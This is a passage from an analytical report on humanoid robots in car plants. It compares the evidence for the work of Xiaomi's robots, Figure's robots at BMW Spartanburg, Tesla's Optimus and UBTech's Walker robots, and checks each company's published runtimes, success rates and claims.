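On 18 November, the Spanish outlet Qué! reported doubts about how much real autonomy the video showed (*Xiaomi's Humanoid Robots Now Work Eight Hours at a Stretch* (2026)). Maxam raised similar questions three days later, citing the electric-vehicle site Electrek's point that Xiaomi had given neither the number of parts sorted nor a success rate.

The video can't establish whether the robots worked without human help. It runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed, so a 30-second pause can last as little as 0.3 seconds on screen. Even an unedited recording could not rule out teleoperation.

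Xiaomi's July account of the bin-folding station mentions a remote system that lets staff take over a robot when something dangerous or irreversible might happen. The system is a sensible precaution, and its existence isn't evidence that anyone used it during the eight hours. But someone could have helped the robots remotely even if the safety staff beside them never intervened.

Xiaomi says the robots detected and corrected problems without human intervention throughout the run. It does not appear to have answered the doubts since then. A log of every remote takeover, even one stating that there were none, would answer them much better than a longer video.

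### How far each task had got by December

Maxam's article of 21 November still relied on the announcement of 3 November, and no newer factory results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. On the evidence up to then, none of Xiaomi's tasks had passed stage 3, a short trial at a live station.

| Task | Latest success rate | Longest run disclosed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading self-tapping nuts | 98% (July) | 3 hours (March) | 3 |
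| Sorting side covers | 90% (July) | 8 hours (November) | 3 |
| Folding parts bins | 90% (July) | None | 3, tentatively |
| Mounting the front emblem | None | None | Unclear |

Side-cover sorting is the closest to stage 4, which requires whole shifts over weeks or months, but Xiaomi has shown only one whole shift. The nut station has the best success rate and the longest history. The robots may well have worked there regularly between March and July, but Xiaomi has published no schedule or total hours. The company reported stable operation for bin folding without saying for how long, and it has still given no result for the emblem station.

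## Figure's robots at BMW's Spartanburg plant

BMW's pilot with the American robot maker Figure ended in November 2025, about three months before Xiaomi announced its nut-loading trial. Figure reported 1,250 hours of runtime, far more than the one eight-hour day at a live station that Xiaomi has disclosed. The pilot is good evidence that humanoids can keep working for months, but Figure published no success rate, so it is hard to judge how often they make mistakes.

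### From the agreement to live production

On 18 January 2024 Figure, founded in 2022, announced its first commercial agreement, with BMW Manufacturing, the subsidiary that runs the Spartanburg plant. Figure (2024) said it would first look for suitable jobs and then bring its robots into the plant in stages. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, said the partnership would start small and grow if the robots met performance targets. Figure did not disclose how many robots BMW would use (Autoblog, 2024). Popular Science's *BMW plans to put humanoid robots in a South Carolina factory* reported, citing a spokesperson, that Figure aimed to have robots performing in the plant at some point in 2024.

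Figure met that goal in a limited sense. In August 2024 BMW announced that Figure 02, Figure's second model, had completed a trial lasting several weeks in the body shop, where it placed sheet-metal parts in fixtures. The two-legged robot is about 1.70 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms (BMW Group, 2024). The trial probably belongs in stage 3, a short trial at a live station, because BMW described a real production environment. BMW published no count of parts or cycles.

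By the time of the August announcement, no Figure robots remained at the plant, and BMW had set no timetable for bringing them back. The two companies planned to keep collecting data and training the robot in the meantime.

In November 2024 Figure posted a video from BMW. The post, as quoted by Robotic Gizmos, described an "autonomous fleet" working 400% faster and with a success rate seven times higher. Figure gave no baseline for either number. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate must have been about 14% or lower (100 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3). A rise from 5% to 35% would fit the claim, as would one from 14% to 98%.

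Figure also said the robot made up to 1,000 placements a day, according to BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024). BMW later said that the robot worked only outside production hours until March 2025. If so, these were practice placements, and the winter of 2024–25 counts as stage 2 even though the robot was inside a working car plant.

### The dispute over the "fleet"

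In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. Jason Del Rey asked BMW for details and published the answers in Fortune that April. Steve Wilson, a BMW spokesperson, said that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at a time and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. He would not say whether the plant had just one robot or several that took turns.

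Adcock told a conference in early March that the robots were running every day. Sometime that month the robot did move into live production, but BMW described the work as one robot doing the same limited task. On 31 March Adcock posted a video of it and commented that this was not a test. A second robot stood idle beside the first. Fortune asked whether it was a spare for when the first ran low on power, or just a prop. BMW declined to answer and Figure did not respond.

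The February post suggested that several robots were helping to build cars, when BMW had one robot practising after hours. Adcock's claim could be read in a way that fits BMW's account, since two robots taking turns might count as a very small fleet, and "end-to-end" might mean that a robot did the whole of one task, from picking up the part to putting it down. Few readers would have understood it that way. Fortune noted a Reuters report from the same month that Figure was trying to raise $1.5 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion, so investors had a particular interest in how far the work at BMW had got.

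Adcock publicly threatened to sue a publication over its coverage of the BMW work, Temkin reported from a technology conference in June (*Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*, 2025). The pilot later grew well beyond what Fortune had described in April. The partnership is therefore more substantial than sceptics might have expected, but this later growth doesn't make the February post accurate.

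### Loading the welding fixture

Figure's robot took over a worker's job of loading the welding fixture, a frame that holds the sheet metal in place. It picked up parts with both hands, carried them to an enclosed welding cell and set three of them on the fixture. Conventional six-axis robots then welded the parts together and passed them to the main line.

The station had a cycle of 84 seconds, slightly longer than the 76 seconds at Xiaomi's plant. The robot had 37 seconds of each cycle to load the fixture after the cell door opened. The other 47 seconds were presumably for welding and preparing for the next car. Figure allowed the robot two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target.

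A tolerance of 5 millimetres is looser than the "millimetre precision" BMW described. It is still demanding for a robot that has just walked over carrying a sheet of metal, because any error in foot placement changes the position of its hands. Figure therefore built tools to calibrate the robots on site so that different robots would perform alike.

Figure estimated that its robots walked more than 1.2 million steps and 200 miles during the whole pilot. Over about 30,000 cycles, that averages 40 steps and a little under 11 metres per cycle, or about 27 centimetres per step. Xiaomi's robots stood in place at the nut station in March 2026, so the Spartanburg pilot is much better evidence that a two-legged robot can walk and handle parts for long periods. It doesn't show that the job needed legs, because a wheeled robot might have covered the same few metres of floor.

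BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new technology. According to BMW Group, the project had to involve IT, occupational safety, process management and logistics from the first tests. BMW also connected the robot to its existing systems through standard interfaces. The company reported that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than expected, but didn't say how long it had expected this to take. Live production started about seven months after the announcement of the first trial.

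### The totals and the calendar

Figure reported these totals when it retired the robots in November 2025:

- more than 90,000 parts loaded
- more than 30,000 BMW X3s to whose production the robots contributed
- more than 1,250 hours of runtime
- ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday

BMW repeated Figure's counts in February 2026. This makes them more credible, because BMW could check them against its own production records. But both companies may have relied on the same robot logs, and neither has published any.

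The number of cars adds almost no information beyond the number of parts. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which suggests that each cycle served one car. For each X3, the robots put three pieces of sheet metal on a fixture.

Figure says the pilot lasted eleven months, while BMW says ten. Both numbers appear in the BMW Group (2026) press release that introduced the next robot, with ten months in BMW's text and eleven in a quotation from Adcock. Live production began in March 2025 and so lasted nine months at most, so both counts probably include some of the practice outside production hours.

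The robots also could not have worked ten-hour shifts every weekday for that long. Ten or eleven months of such shifts would total roughly 2,200 to 2,400 hours, before subtracting holidays. The reported 1,250 hours equal only 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which fits the six months of daily runtime in Figure's report. The report also describes a gradual start, with robots reaching the plant within six months of Figure 02 first running and full deployment beginning within ten. BMW had told Fortune to expect short intervals of live production at first. The robots therefore probably practiced over the winter, worked briefly on the line in the spring, and ran full shifts for about six months until November.

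Six months of ten-hour shifts is long enough for stage 4, sustained shifts at a live station. Describing the pilot as eleven months of ten-hour shifts would overstate how long those shifts lasted by almost a factor of two.

### Why each cycle took 150 seconds of runtime

The totals also allow a rough check on the robots' pace:

1,250 hours × 3,600 ÷ 30,000 cycles = 150 seconds of runtime per cycle

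The required cycle time was 84 seconds. At that pace, the robots could have completed about 53,600 cycles and loaded about 160,000 parts in the same hours, so they reached about 56% of the possible output. They averaged 240 cycles and 720 parts per ten-hour shift, compared with about 429 cycles at full pace. That average is also well short of the up to 1,000 placements a day that Figure had advertised in November 2024.

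Runtime includes waiting, so this does not mean that a robot took 150 seconds to load a fixture. But if every cycle took 84 seconds, the robots would have waited 44% of the time, or nearly four and a half hours of each ten-hour shift. Normal breaks would account for only part of that.

Practice could account for more, since Figure may have included hours outside production in the runtime while counting only the parts that went into cars. If 300 of the 1,250 hours were practice, the remaining hours would give 114 seconds per cycle.

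The number of robots matters too. BMW's statement refers to "the robot" in the singular, but Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two took part. If Figure added up the hours of two robots and one was sometimes switched on but idle, the station ran for fewer than 1,250 hours. Adding the hours together can't easily explain the whole gap, because if both robots had run side by side the whole time, the station would have run for 625 hours with a cycle every 75 seconds, faster than BMW required.

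Other possible explanations are less favorable to the robots. They may have taken longer than 84 seconds per car for much of the pilot, or failed often enough that engineers had to stop and reset them. Workers may have loaded the fixture for some cars while a robot was out of action. If a car did come through every 84 seconds, workers or other machines must have loaded the fixture for 189 of the 429 cars in an average shift.

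These explanations could all be partly true, and the published totals aren't enough to separate them. Figure would also need to publish the hours the station ran, the cycles the robots attempted, and the cycles people completed for them.

### Targets without results

Figure disclosed three measures of the robots' progress, more detail than most companies have given about their pilots. It published the targets but not the robots' results.

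| Measure | Target | Result published |
|---|---|---|
| Total cycle time | 84 seconds | None |
| Loading time | 37 seconds | None |
| Cycles with all three parts loaded correctly | Over 99% per shift | None |
| Interventions | Zero per shift | None |

The last two targets were hard to meet together. At one cycle every 84 seconds, a 99% success rate means a failure every 140 minutes, or about four in a ten-hour shift. To reach zero interventions as well, the robot or the station would have had to handle all four without help.

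Assembly Magazine pointed out at the time that Figure had not shared data on how well the robots met their goals. The company must have some, because in its report it credits "every intervention logged" with helping to improve the next model, which means that people intervened and Figure kept a record. Figure may have withheld the data to keep it from competitors, so its absence doesn't prove that the results were bad. But if the robots had met all three targets, Figure would have had every reason to say so, and it announced only totals.

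BMW concluded that the pilot showed "measurable added value" but published no measurement of it, such as working hours saved or the cost of loading a part.

Other websites have published their own numbers. iFactory's *BMW Spartanburg Figure 02 Pilot* lists an initial success rate of about 94% for Figure 02 and 98.7% for Figure 03 on sheet metal. Neither rate comes from the published accounts of Figure or BMW, which announced a different job for Figure 03 at Spartanburg. The same page dates the 30,000-car milestone to October 2024, months before Figure 02 began live production. Tilacum treats 99% as an achieved result, credits it to Figure 03, and compares it with success rates for human workers on the line. Unless Figure or BMW has since released a success rate for the Spartanburg pilot, any quoted rate is best read as a target or as a number with no known basis.

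Unlike these numbers, Xiaomi's 90.2% is an actual result. It looks worse than any of them, but nobody outside Figure and BMW can say whether Figure 02 did better.

### The forearm, and the end of the pilot

Figure was more open about hardware failures, which were most common in the forearm. The forearm has to let the wrist move in three directions while fitting motors and electronics that give off heat into a narrow space. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, and the cables had to move with the joint.

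For Figure 03, the engineers removed both the board and the moving cables. Each wrist motor's controller now communicates directly with the main computer, which leaves fewer parts to fail and makes the heat easier to manage. An afternoon's laboratory demonstration would be unlikely to reveal this kind of fault, which appears after hundreds of hours of use.

Figure described the hardware failures as "minimal" but didn't say how many there were. Even a few could have mattered, depending on the repair time. An hour spent replacing a forearm means about 43 missed cycles at the required pace, unless a second robot or a worker takes over. Figure hasn't published repair times, or tests showing how much longer the new wrist lasts.

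Figure took the BMW robots back to its headquarters in November 2025 as part of its retirement of all Figure 02 robots. It has not announced a replacement for them at the welding station. In February 2026 BMW said the two companies were still evaluating further uses for Figure 03, and the job they chose was in another part of the plant.

This is the main reason to stop at stage 4. The January 2024 agreement was commercial, but the companies never disclosed what BMW paid or for what work, and BMW consistently called the project a pilot. A plant that relied on the robots for staffing would probably have needed replacements as soon as they left. Their departure isn't evidence that the pilot had failed, because the model's retirement reasonably explains the timing.

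### Figure 03 and the sequencing job

On 25 June 2026 BMW announced that Figure 03 would work on sequencing in Hall 52, where the plant assembles the X3. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and places them in the right slots of a trolley. The trolley then goes to a collection point, and an automated train or transport robot takes it to the line.

Sequencing is more like the side-cover sorting that Xiaomi's robots do than like loading a welding fixture. At the fixture, the same three parts went to the same places every time, but parts to be sequenced may have shifted or turned in their container, or may lie partly hidden under others. A badly placed sheet of metal can also hold up the welding cell, whereas a part in the wrong trolley slot might go unnoticed until a worker reaches for it at the line. A useful success rate would therefore have to count whether the robot chose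 the right part and slot, as well as whether it placed the part properly.

Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its hands, which should help when its arms or the side of a container block the view from its head. A vision-language-action model called Helix 02 controls its movements. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes how the model coordinates the hands, arms, torso and feet so that the robot can step and shift its weight while holding a part. The robot has to handle thin-walled parts delicately and then pull a heavy metal cart on swivelling wheels.

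Figure argues that neither fixed automation nor a conventional robot arm could do this work. That is plausible if one machine must do the whole job, because an arm bolted to the floor can't take a cart away. But BMW's transport robots already move parts around the plant, and a carmaker could split the job between a picking arm and a vehicle. Figure did not compare its robots' cost or speed with those of such a system.

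Figure called the work a "first demonstration" of Figure 03 in logistics at Spartanburg. BMW also wrote that Figure was demonstrating the robots, though it said in the same announcement that it looked forward to deploying them. Trade coverage called it a deployment, as in The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026).

A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics, in *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, that the company was still validating the robot and gathering experience. BMW would not give a target for the number of robots, but it considers sequencing suitable for expansion in principle because the job is common in car plants. Figure reports that its own factory has a capacity of 12,000 robots a year and expects to reach 100,000 within four years. BMW has not said it will buy any particular share of them.

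Figure 03 can work for four or five hours before it needs to charge, according to Automotive Logistics, and a second robot can then take over. Wireless charging makes the change easier, but BMW would still have to pay for at least two robots to cover one post for a ten-hour shift without a break. Xiaomi's robots also covered for each other during their eight-hour run.

In August, The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) still described the humanoids at Spartanburg as undergoing field tests. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published a cycle time, success rate, parts count or length of run for Figure 03 at the plant. BMW's spokesperson said the robot was being integrated into real production logistics, which would point to stage 3, but without numbers for that work, the public evidence supports only stage 1. Figure's newer robot has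 therefore shown less at Spartanburg so far than the model it replaced.

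## Tesla's Optimus in Tesla's own factories

Like Xiaomi, Tesla makes its own humanoid robot and can test it in its own car plants. Tesla unveiled the two-legged robot, Optimus, in 2022, according to Quartz. Tesla doesn't appear to have published a success rate, cycle time, runtime or parts count for any job Optimus has done in a factory. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the factories were not using the robot to any material extent. By August Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, but most of them went into testing, training and data collection.

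### What Optimus has done in the plants

Sorting battery cells is the task most often linked with Optimus since 2024, but Tesla does not appear to have reported a result for it to shareholders. In 2025, unnamed sources told the press that the robots carrying batteries in Tesla's battery workshop were less efficient than the workers there. The sources did not say how many robots there were or how much less efficient they were. That year, Electrek's *Tesla Optimus is in shambles as head of program exits, production delayed* also reported that the robot had yet to prove useful in Tesla's factories.

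On the earnings call of 28 January 2026, an investor asked how many Optimus robots were performing production tasks, what those tasks were, and how they had affected output. Musk gave no number and named no task. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), he said that Optimus had done "some basic tasks in the factory" but was "still in the R&D phase". He added that it was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" and was there mainly to learn. Tesla retires old versions as it develops new ones, so the robots behind earlier claims may no longer be in use.

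Electrek later described this answer as an admission that no Optimus robot was doing "useful work". Musk's words could also mean that a robot did a little useful work while it learned. The difference hardly matters, because Tesla would have had every reason to mention a good factory result when asked.

On the April call Musk said the robots would start with "simple skills in the factory". *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a September report by the technology publication The Information on the robots in Tesla's plants. According to that report, Tesla kept them in tightly controlled, supervised areas and had programmed them for specific tasks.

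| Reported use | Place | Number of robots | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting or carrying battery cells, 2024–25 | A battery workshop | Not disclosed | None from Tesla |
| "Basic tasks", by January 2026 | "The factory" | Not disclosed | None |
| Specific programmed tasks, September 2026 | Supervised factory areas | Not disclosed | None |

A robot that can do only one job may still be useful. Figure's robot at Spartanburg had a single task, as did Xiaomi's robots at the nut station. Those companies named the station and described the work, but Tesla has not said what its robots do in the supervised areas or whether the parts they handle go into cars.

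### Musk's targets and the results

According to Fortune (2026), Musk had earlier said that Tesla would begin "low production" of Optimus by 2025 for use in its own factories. He hoped "high production" would follow in 2026, when other companies could use the robots too.

The number of robots Tesla planned for 2025 varied. On the January 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it was aiming for several thousand, according to Fortune (2025), while Electrek reports that Musk predicted roughly 10,000. In March, he told employees he wanted at least 5,000, up from the few dozen Tesla had built in 2024 (heise online's *Optimus Bot*).

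Tesla fell far short of these targets. DIGITIMES reported that Tesla had completed close to 1,000 robots by the end of May 2025 and then paused production for a redesign. TrendForce relayed reports that Tesla had cut its goal to 2,000 for the rest of the year. Quartz, citing The Information, put output in the "hundreds". A total slightly under 1,000 would fit both the DIGITIMES and Quartz accounts.

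| Target | What was later reported |
|---|---|
| Low production by 2025, for use in Tesla's factories | Hundreds built, but no material factory use by January 2026 |
| Several thousand robots in 2025 | Close to 1,000 by the end of May, then a pause |
| Use by other companies in 2026 | Outside deliveries now expected around the end of 2027 |
| Optimus 3 unveiled within "a few months" of January 2026 | No unveiling by early December 2026 |
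| Significant production volume by about the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
| A useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla has come closest to meeting the production target for the end of 2026, although "significant" could mean almost any number. The targets for useful work are even vaguer. Musk has set no measure for Optimus comparable to the target success rate Figure set for its robot at Spartanburg, so it will be hard to tell at the end of 2027 whether Optimus has become "useful".

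### Turning car lines into robot lines

In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would stop making its Model S and Model X cars and use their space at the Fremont plant in California to build Optimus. His long-term goal is to build a million robots a year there. According to Lambert, Tesla ended production of the two cars in early May and moved workers and engineers from those lines, and dozens more from the Model Y, to the robot programme.

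Tesla's conversion was still at an early stage in the summer. The *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed the status of Optimus production in both California and Texas as "Construction". Three months later, the *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed the same status and gave no figure for installed capacity at either site. Tesla wrote that it had removed the old car lines at Fremont, was installing its first Optimus lines and expected to start production soon.

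Tesla was already making robots in small batches. The Information reported a few dozen a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, with managers aiming for more than 1,000 by the end of the year. On a call in October, Musk said that early production had begun on the high-volume line and that most of the equipment for a million robots a year was in place. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported from the call that reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take at least another year. Production of 500 robots a week would be 2.5% of that rate.

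Musk attributes the slow start to nearly every part being new. A carmaker can buy wheels, mirrors and glass from existing suppliers, but Tesla has had to build a supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself. Production can go only as fast as the slowest of the robot's thousands of parts. The Information's account supports this, describing misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers who could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

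The Texas site is for a later version, Optimus 4. Electrek reports that Musk expected production there to begin around the summer of 2027. On the July 2026 call, he gave an "aspirational" figure of 10 million Optimus 4 robots a year (transcript in AllMind, 2026).

### Why output is not evidence of factory work

Robots coming off the Fremont line show that Tesla can manufacture Optimus, but not that Optimus can do a car worker's job, because people and conventional machines can build every one of the robots. Converting the line didn't automate any car assembly either, since Tesla stopped assembling two car models and began assembling Optimus in the same space.

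Tesla wrote in July that the first robots would go to its "Optimus Academy" to practise tasks, supply training data and help engineers develop new functions. In October the company said it planned to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this practice. At 500 a week, that would take up all production for 20 to 40 weeks, so Tesla could build more humanoids than any other carmaker without using any of them to make cars.

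Tesla intends to sell a different version of Optimus from the one it makes now. According to The Information, that version still has to pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

Tesla built 451,758 vehicles in the second quarter of 2026, but it attributed none of that output to Optimus in its quarterly update. BMW and Figure's car count at least linked a robot to a particular station and car model. In January Musk said he expected the number of people working at Fremont to rise. More staff could work alongside useful robots, but his forecast gives no sign that Optimus is about to take over jobs there.

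### Hands, forearms and wear

On Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Musk said the hand and forearm are harder to develop than the rest of the robot's body combined, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. In 2024 Tesla presented a hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent movements, such as bending a finger at one joint), twice as many as the previous hand. Motors in the forearm move the fingers through parts modelled on human tendons.

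This layout keeps the fingers slim enough to handle small parts, but it crowds many motors into the forearm, and the tendons wear as they move. Figure used a different design but also had most of its hardware failures in the forearm. Extra movement makes a hand more capable, but it also adds ways for the hand to fail.

On the October 2026 call, a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts of the hardware and said there were still doubts about the reliability of the robot's custom gears. Musk explained that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and that unlike skin they can't heal. One of his aims was a robot that doesn't wear out after a month. That is a modest standard for a factory, which would want the hand to last for years. At one grasp a minute, a robot working 22 eight-hour shifts a month closes its hand about 10,600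 times in that month.

Other faults came out in 2025 through suppliers rather than Tesla. DIGITIMES listed overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries, and reported that Tesla was testing hands from at least three outside suppliers. It is unclear how many of these faults the newer version has fixed. Musk was still concerned about breakdowns in July 2026, when he pointed out that staff have to carry away a failed Optimus, which weighs 70 kilograms. On a moving car line, a failed robot could block its station until staff removed it.

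The software is also an obstacle, so better hands alone would not be enough. In October Musk said that Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's design. The Information had reported a month earlier that the robots could not yet handle general tasks.

### Public showings and teleoperation

Tesla has shown Optimus to the public much more often than it has described the robot's factory work. At the opening of a Tesla restaurant in Los Angeles in July 2025, one of the robots served popcorn and waved. That December, at Tesla's "Autonomy Visualized" event in Miami, a robot handing out water bottles raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that this and other incidents had led some people to question how autonomous the robots were.

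People who control robots remotely often wear a headset, and a robot would copy the movement of an operator who took it off before disconnecting. This is a plausible explanation for the gesture, which has no obvious purpose when handing out water, but the video can't rule out a software fault. If the robot in Miami was teleoperated, the event was no evidence of what Optimus can do by itself, but it also wouldn't show that people control the robots in Tesla's plants.

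Musk has been sceptical of other companies' demonstrations for much the same reason. In July 2026 he said that the impressive robots on the internet were "pre-programmed or remote controlled" and that "there is no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks". He said Optimus would be the first, which implies that it could not yet do them either.

In October Musk promised to show, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. On 5 December Tesla's British branch posted a video of an Optimus hand fitting parts into a watch, picking up a raspberry and placing a card on a house of cards. The video advertised an exhibition in London, and iNews24 thought it was probably a concept video. Even if the footage is real, it doesn't show how many attempts the robot made or show it working out an unfamiliar job, so it doesn't fulfil Musk's promise.

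### Tesla's reasons for expecting fast progress

Tesla argues that it has advantages other robot makers lack, chiefly its factories, chips and driving software. The factories give it a place to test robots and a large workforce for them to learn from. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI, said in July 2026 that Optimus could learn a great deal by observing workers. A robot with human-like proportions and hands can copy their movements more directly, which is one reason Tesla chose such a difficult hand design. A smaller team records high-quality demonstrations, and reinforcement learning in the Academy is supposed to close the remaining gap.

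This plan is sensible, but cameras don't record how hard a worker presses on a part or what the worker feels when it catches. Tesla's results so far are also unimpressive. Throughout the project, Tesla could test in its own plants without a customer's permission, yet in January 2026 Musk could not point to any material use of Optimus. Xiaomi had the same advantage, and two months later it published a success rate and a cycle time from a live station.

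Tesla's next chip, AI5, will go into Optimus first and should let the robot run larger networks. Tesla plans to install it only around April 2027, so it can't have improved any of the robots built in 2026, and a faster chip won't make the robot's fingers more durable.

Tesla's driving software provides the strongest of the three arguments. Its cars use a single network that turns camera images into steering and speed commands, and Elluswamy says the same team is applying the same approach to Optimus. In July he reported that Tesla taxis using this approach had driven more than 380,000 miles across six cities with nobody supervising them.

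But Tesla reached that point with data from millions of customers' cars, and it has no comparable fleet of robots. Musk acknowledged this in October, and it is the reason for building thousands of robots for the Academy. Factory work also requires a robot to touch parts constantly and with the right force, whereas a driving network mostly has to keep the car from touching anything. The software may well transfer eventually, but success in driving is weak evidence of how soon it will.

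### The position in December 2026

Tesla had not officially presented its newest robot, Optimus 3 (also called V3 or Gen 3), by early December. Pictures of a gold-and-black version appeared in September, according to Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026). CFi.CN's *Musk Admits Optimus V3 Is Eight Months Late* (2026) reports that Tesla first planned to launch it in the first quarter of the year and that Musk again gave no date at the shareholder meeting on 3 December.

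At that meeting, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) confirms that the Fremont line was already building robots. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that Musk didn't say how many robots to expect by that date. Nothing more specific about the robots' factory work seems to have come out since The Information's account in September.

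On this evidence, Optimus is at stage 2, practice away from live production. Some of the robots in the supervised factory areas may have handled parts for real cars, which would put them at stage 3. To show this, Tesla would need to name a station and say how long a robot worked there, how fast and how reliably. A single Figure robot loading sheet metal at Spartanburg got further than Optimus has, although Tesla now builds hundreds of Optimus robots each week.

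## UBTech's Walker robots in Chinese car plants

UBTech, a Hong Kong-listed robot maker in Shenzhen, supplies its Walker humanoids to several Chinese carmakers. Its robots have therefore been in more car plants than Xiaomi's or Figure's, but much less is known about what they did there. Neither UBTech nor the carmakers appear to have published a success rate or cycle time for any car line. UBTech reported sales of 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and 921 in the first half of 2026, but it has not disclosed how many of them work in car plants.

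### The Walker models

UBTech's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* lists three generations of two-legged industrial robot, the Walker S, S1 and S2. In the first phase of trials, UBTech trained robots to work individually, and with the S1 it began coordinating groups. The S1 is 1.72 metres tall and weighs 76 kilograms, according to Hu and Cheng (2025) in the Chinese newspaper People's Daily.

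The S2, released in July 2025, can handle loads of up to 15 kilograms from the floor to a height of 1.8 metres. The most useful change for a factory is that the robot can replace its own battery in three minutes without switching off. According to a UBTECH brochure, it swaps or charges its battery depending on how urgent its task is. The three-minute swap would be an advantage over Xiaomi's robots, which had to leave their station to charge during their eight-hour run.

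UBTech describes the result as 24-hour continuous operation, but this claim is about the power supply, and the company does not appear to have published a record of an S2 working in a plant for 24 hours. Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that a person still had to change the robot's hand for different tasks (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). An S2 could therefore work through the night on one job but might need help to start another.

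UBTech has since introduced the S3, which the company says weighs 59.3 kilograms and runs for up to eight hours on a charge. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Unveils New-Generation Walker S3, Edge Computing Power Reaches 2,070 TOPS* (2026) cautions that the robot has yet to prove its stability on a production line.

### The carmakers

*UBTECH Reports 27.5% Revenue Growth in H1 2025* (zhangxinyue, 2025) lists UBTech's partners as BYD, Dongfeng Liuzhou, Geely, FAW-Volkswagen's Qingdao branch, Audi FAW and BAIC's electric car business. It is much harder to establish what the robots did at each plant than to confirm who the partners are.

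**NIO.** The Taiwanese financial news site cnyes reported in July 2025 that Walker S robots had entered NIO, BYD and Audi FAW plants for tasks including quality inspection and labeling, but it did not specify which tasks they did at each plant. Heise's *UBTech* lists NIO among the carmakers that had used humanoids as "lone wolves" on single repetitive jobs, which suggests one robot at a time.

**BYD.** UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, said in April 2025 that the Walker S series was in trials at BYD, Geely, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the delivery company SF Express (Huanqiu). He did not say how many robots were involved. BYD is also a customer of UBTech's logistics subsidiary, UQI, which has put nearly 10,000 robots into car plants around the world, according to Gasgoo. Most of those must be other kinds of robots, such as the self-driving carts and forklifts UQI makes, because UBTech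 sold only about 2,000 full-size humanoids to all customers in the 18 months to June 2026.

**Audi FAW and FAW-Volkswagen.** The cnyes report on inspection and labelling mentions Audi FAW, but again gives no number of robots or length of trial. There is little public evidence about FAW-Volkswagen in Qingdao beyond its inclusion on the partner list.

The Chinese technology site OFweek reported that Walker robots had completed the single-robot phase of training in "multiple automotive factories", but did not say whether Dongfeng Liuzhou's plant was one of them. UBTech also has a robot factory in Liuzhou, but that factory's output is not evidence that the robots have worked in Dongfeng's plant.

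In its annual results, UBTech describes some car-plant tasks in more detail without naming the plants. The S2 can sort parts from racks, check that a kit of parts is complete, plug in and unplug a charging connector, and test air conditioning for leaks. Inspection suits an early robot because a slow or failed check need not damage a part. But a missed defect can continue down the line, so useful results would include the share of defects the robot caught and how often it rejected good parts. UBTech also lists parts assembly among the trial tasks, but there is no published result for a Walker fastening anything on a car.

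None of these carmakers seems to have published its own results. The closest thing to a customer's assessment comes from Airbus. In January 2026 UBTech announced that Airbus had bought the S2 for joint work on using humanoids in aircraft manufacturing (Xinhua, *China's UBTECH expands overseas reach with Airbus robot deal*, 2026). Airbus described the project to the Financial Times as "a very early concept testing phase". Both statements can be true, and UBTech's work in car plants may well also be less advanced than its partner list suggests.

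Six months later, the S2 was still at the validation stage with at least one new customer. In July 2026, UBTech's South Korean partner signed a memorandum with the car-parts supplier AJIN Industrial to validate the S2 and the wheeled Cruzr Y1 robot, according to Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robot 'First Stock', Enters South Korean Automotive Production Line* (2026).

### The multi-robot trial at Zeekr

Zeekr, Geely's premium electric brand, has the best-documented Walker trials. In the first, a Walker S Lite packed and secured cargo beside staff at the Ningbo plant for 21 consecutive days, UBTech reported through Shenzhen Government Online. UBTech did not say how many hours a day the robot worked or how much it packed.

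The second trial was much larger. The Star's *Dozens of humanoid robots capable of working together* (2025) reports that several Walker S1 robots had been in the plant since autumn 2024 and that UBTech tested several dozen working together. China Daily's *UBTECH robots transform production at Zeekr factory* (2025) says they worked in final assembly, quality inspection, door assembly and the SPS area, where workers or robots gather parts into kits. Their tasks were carrying heavy loads, sorting, assembly and quality control.

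A system called BrainNet coordinated the robots. Newsgd describes two levels:

1. A "super brain", built on a large model that reasons about images and text, plans work for the production line as a whole.
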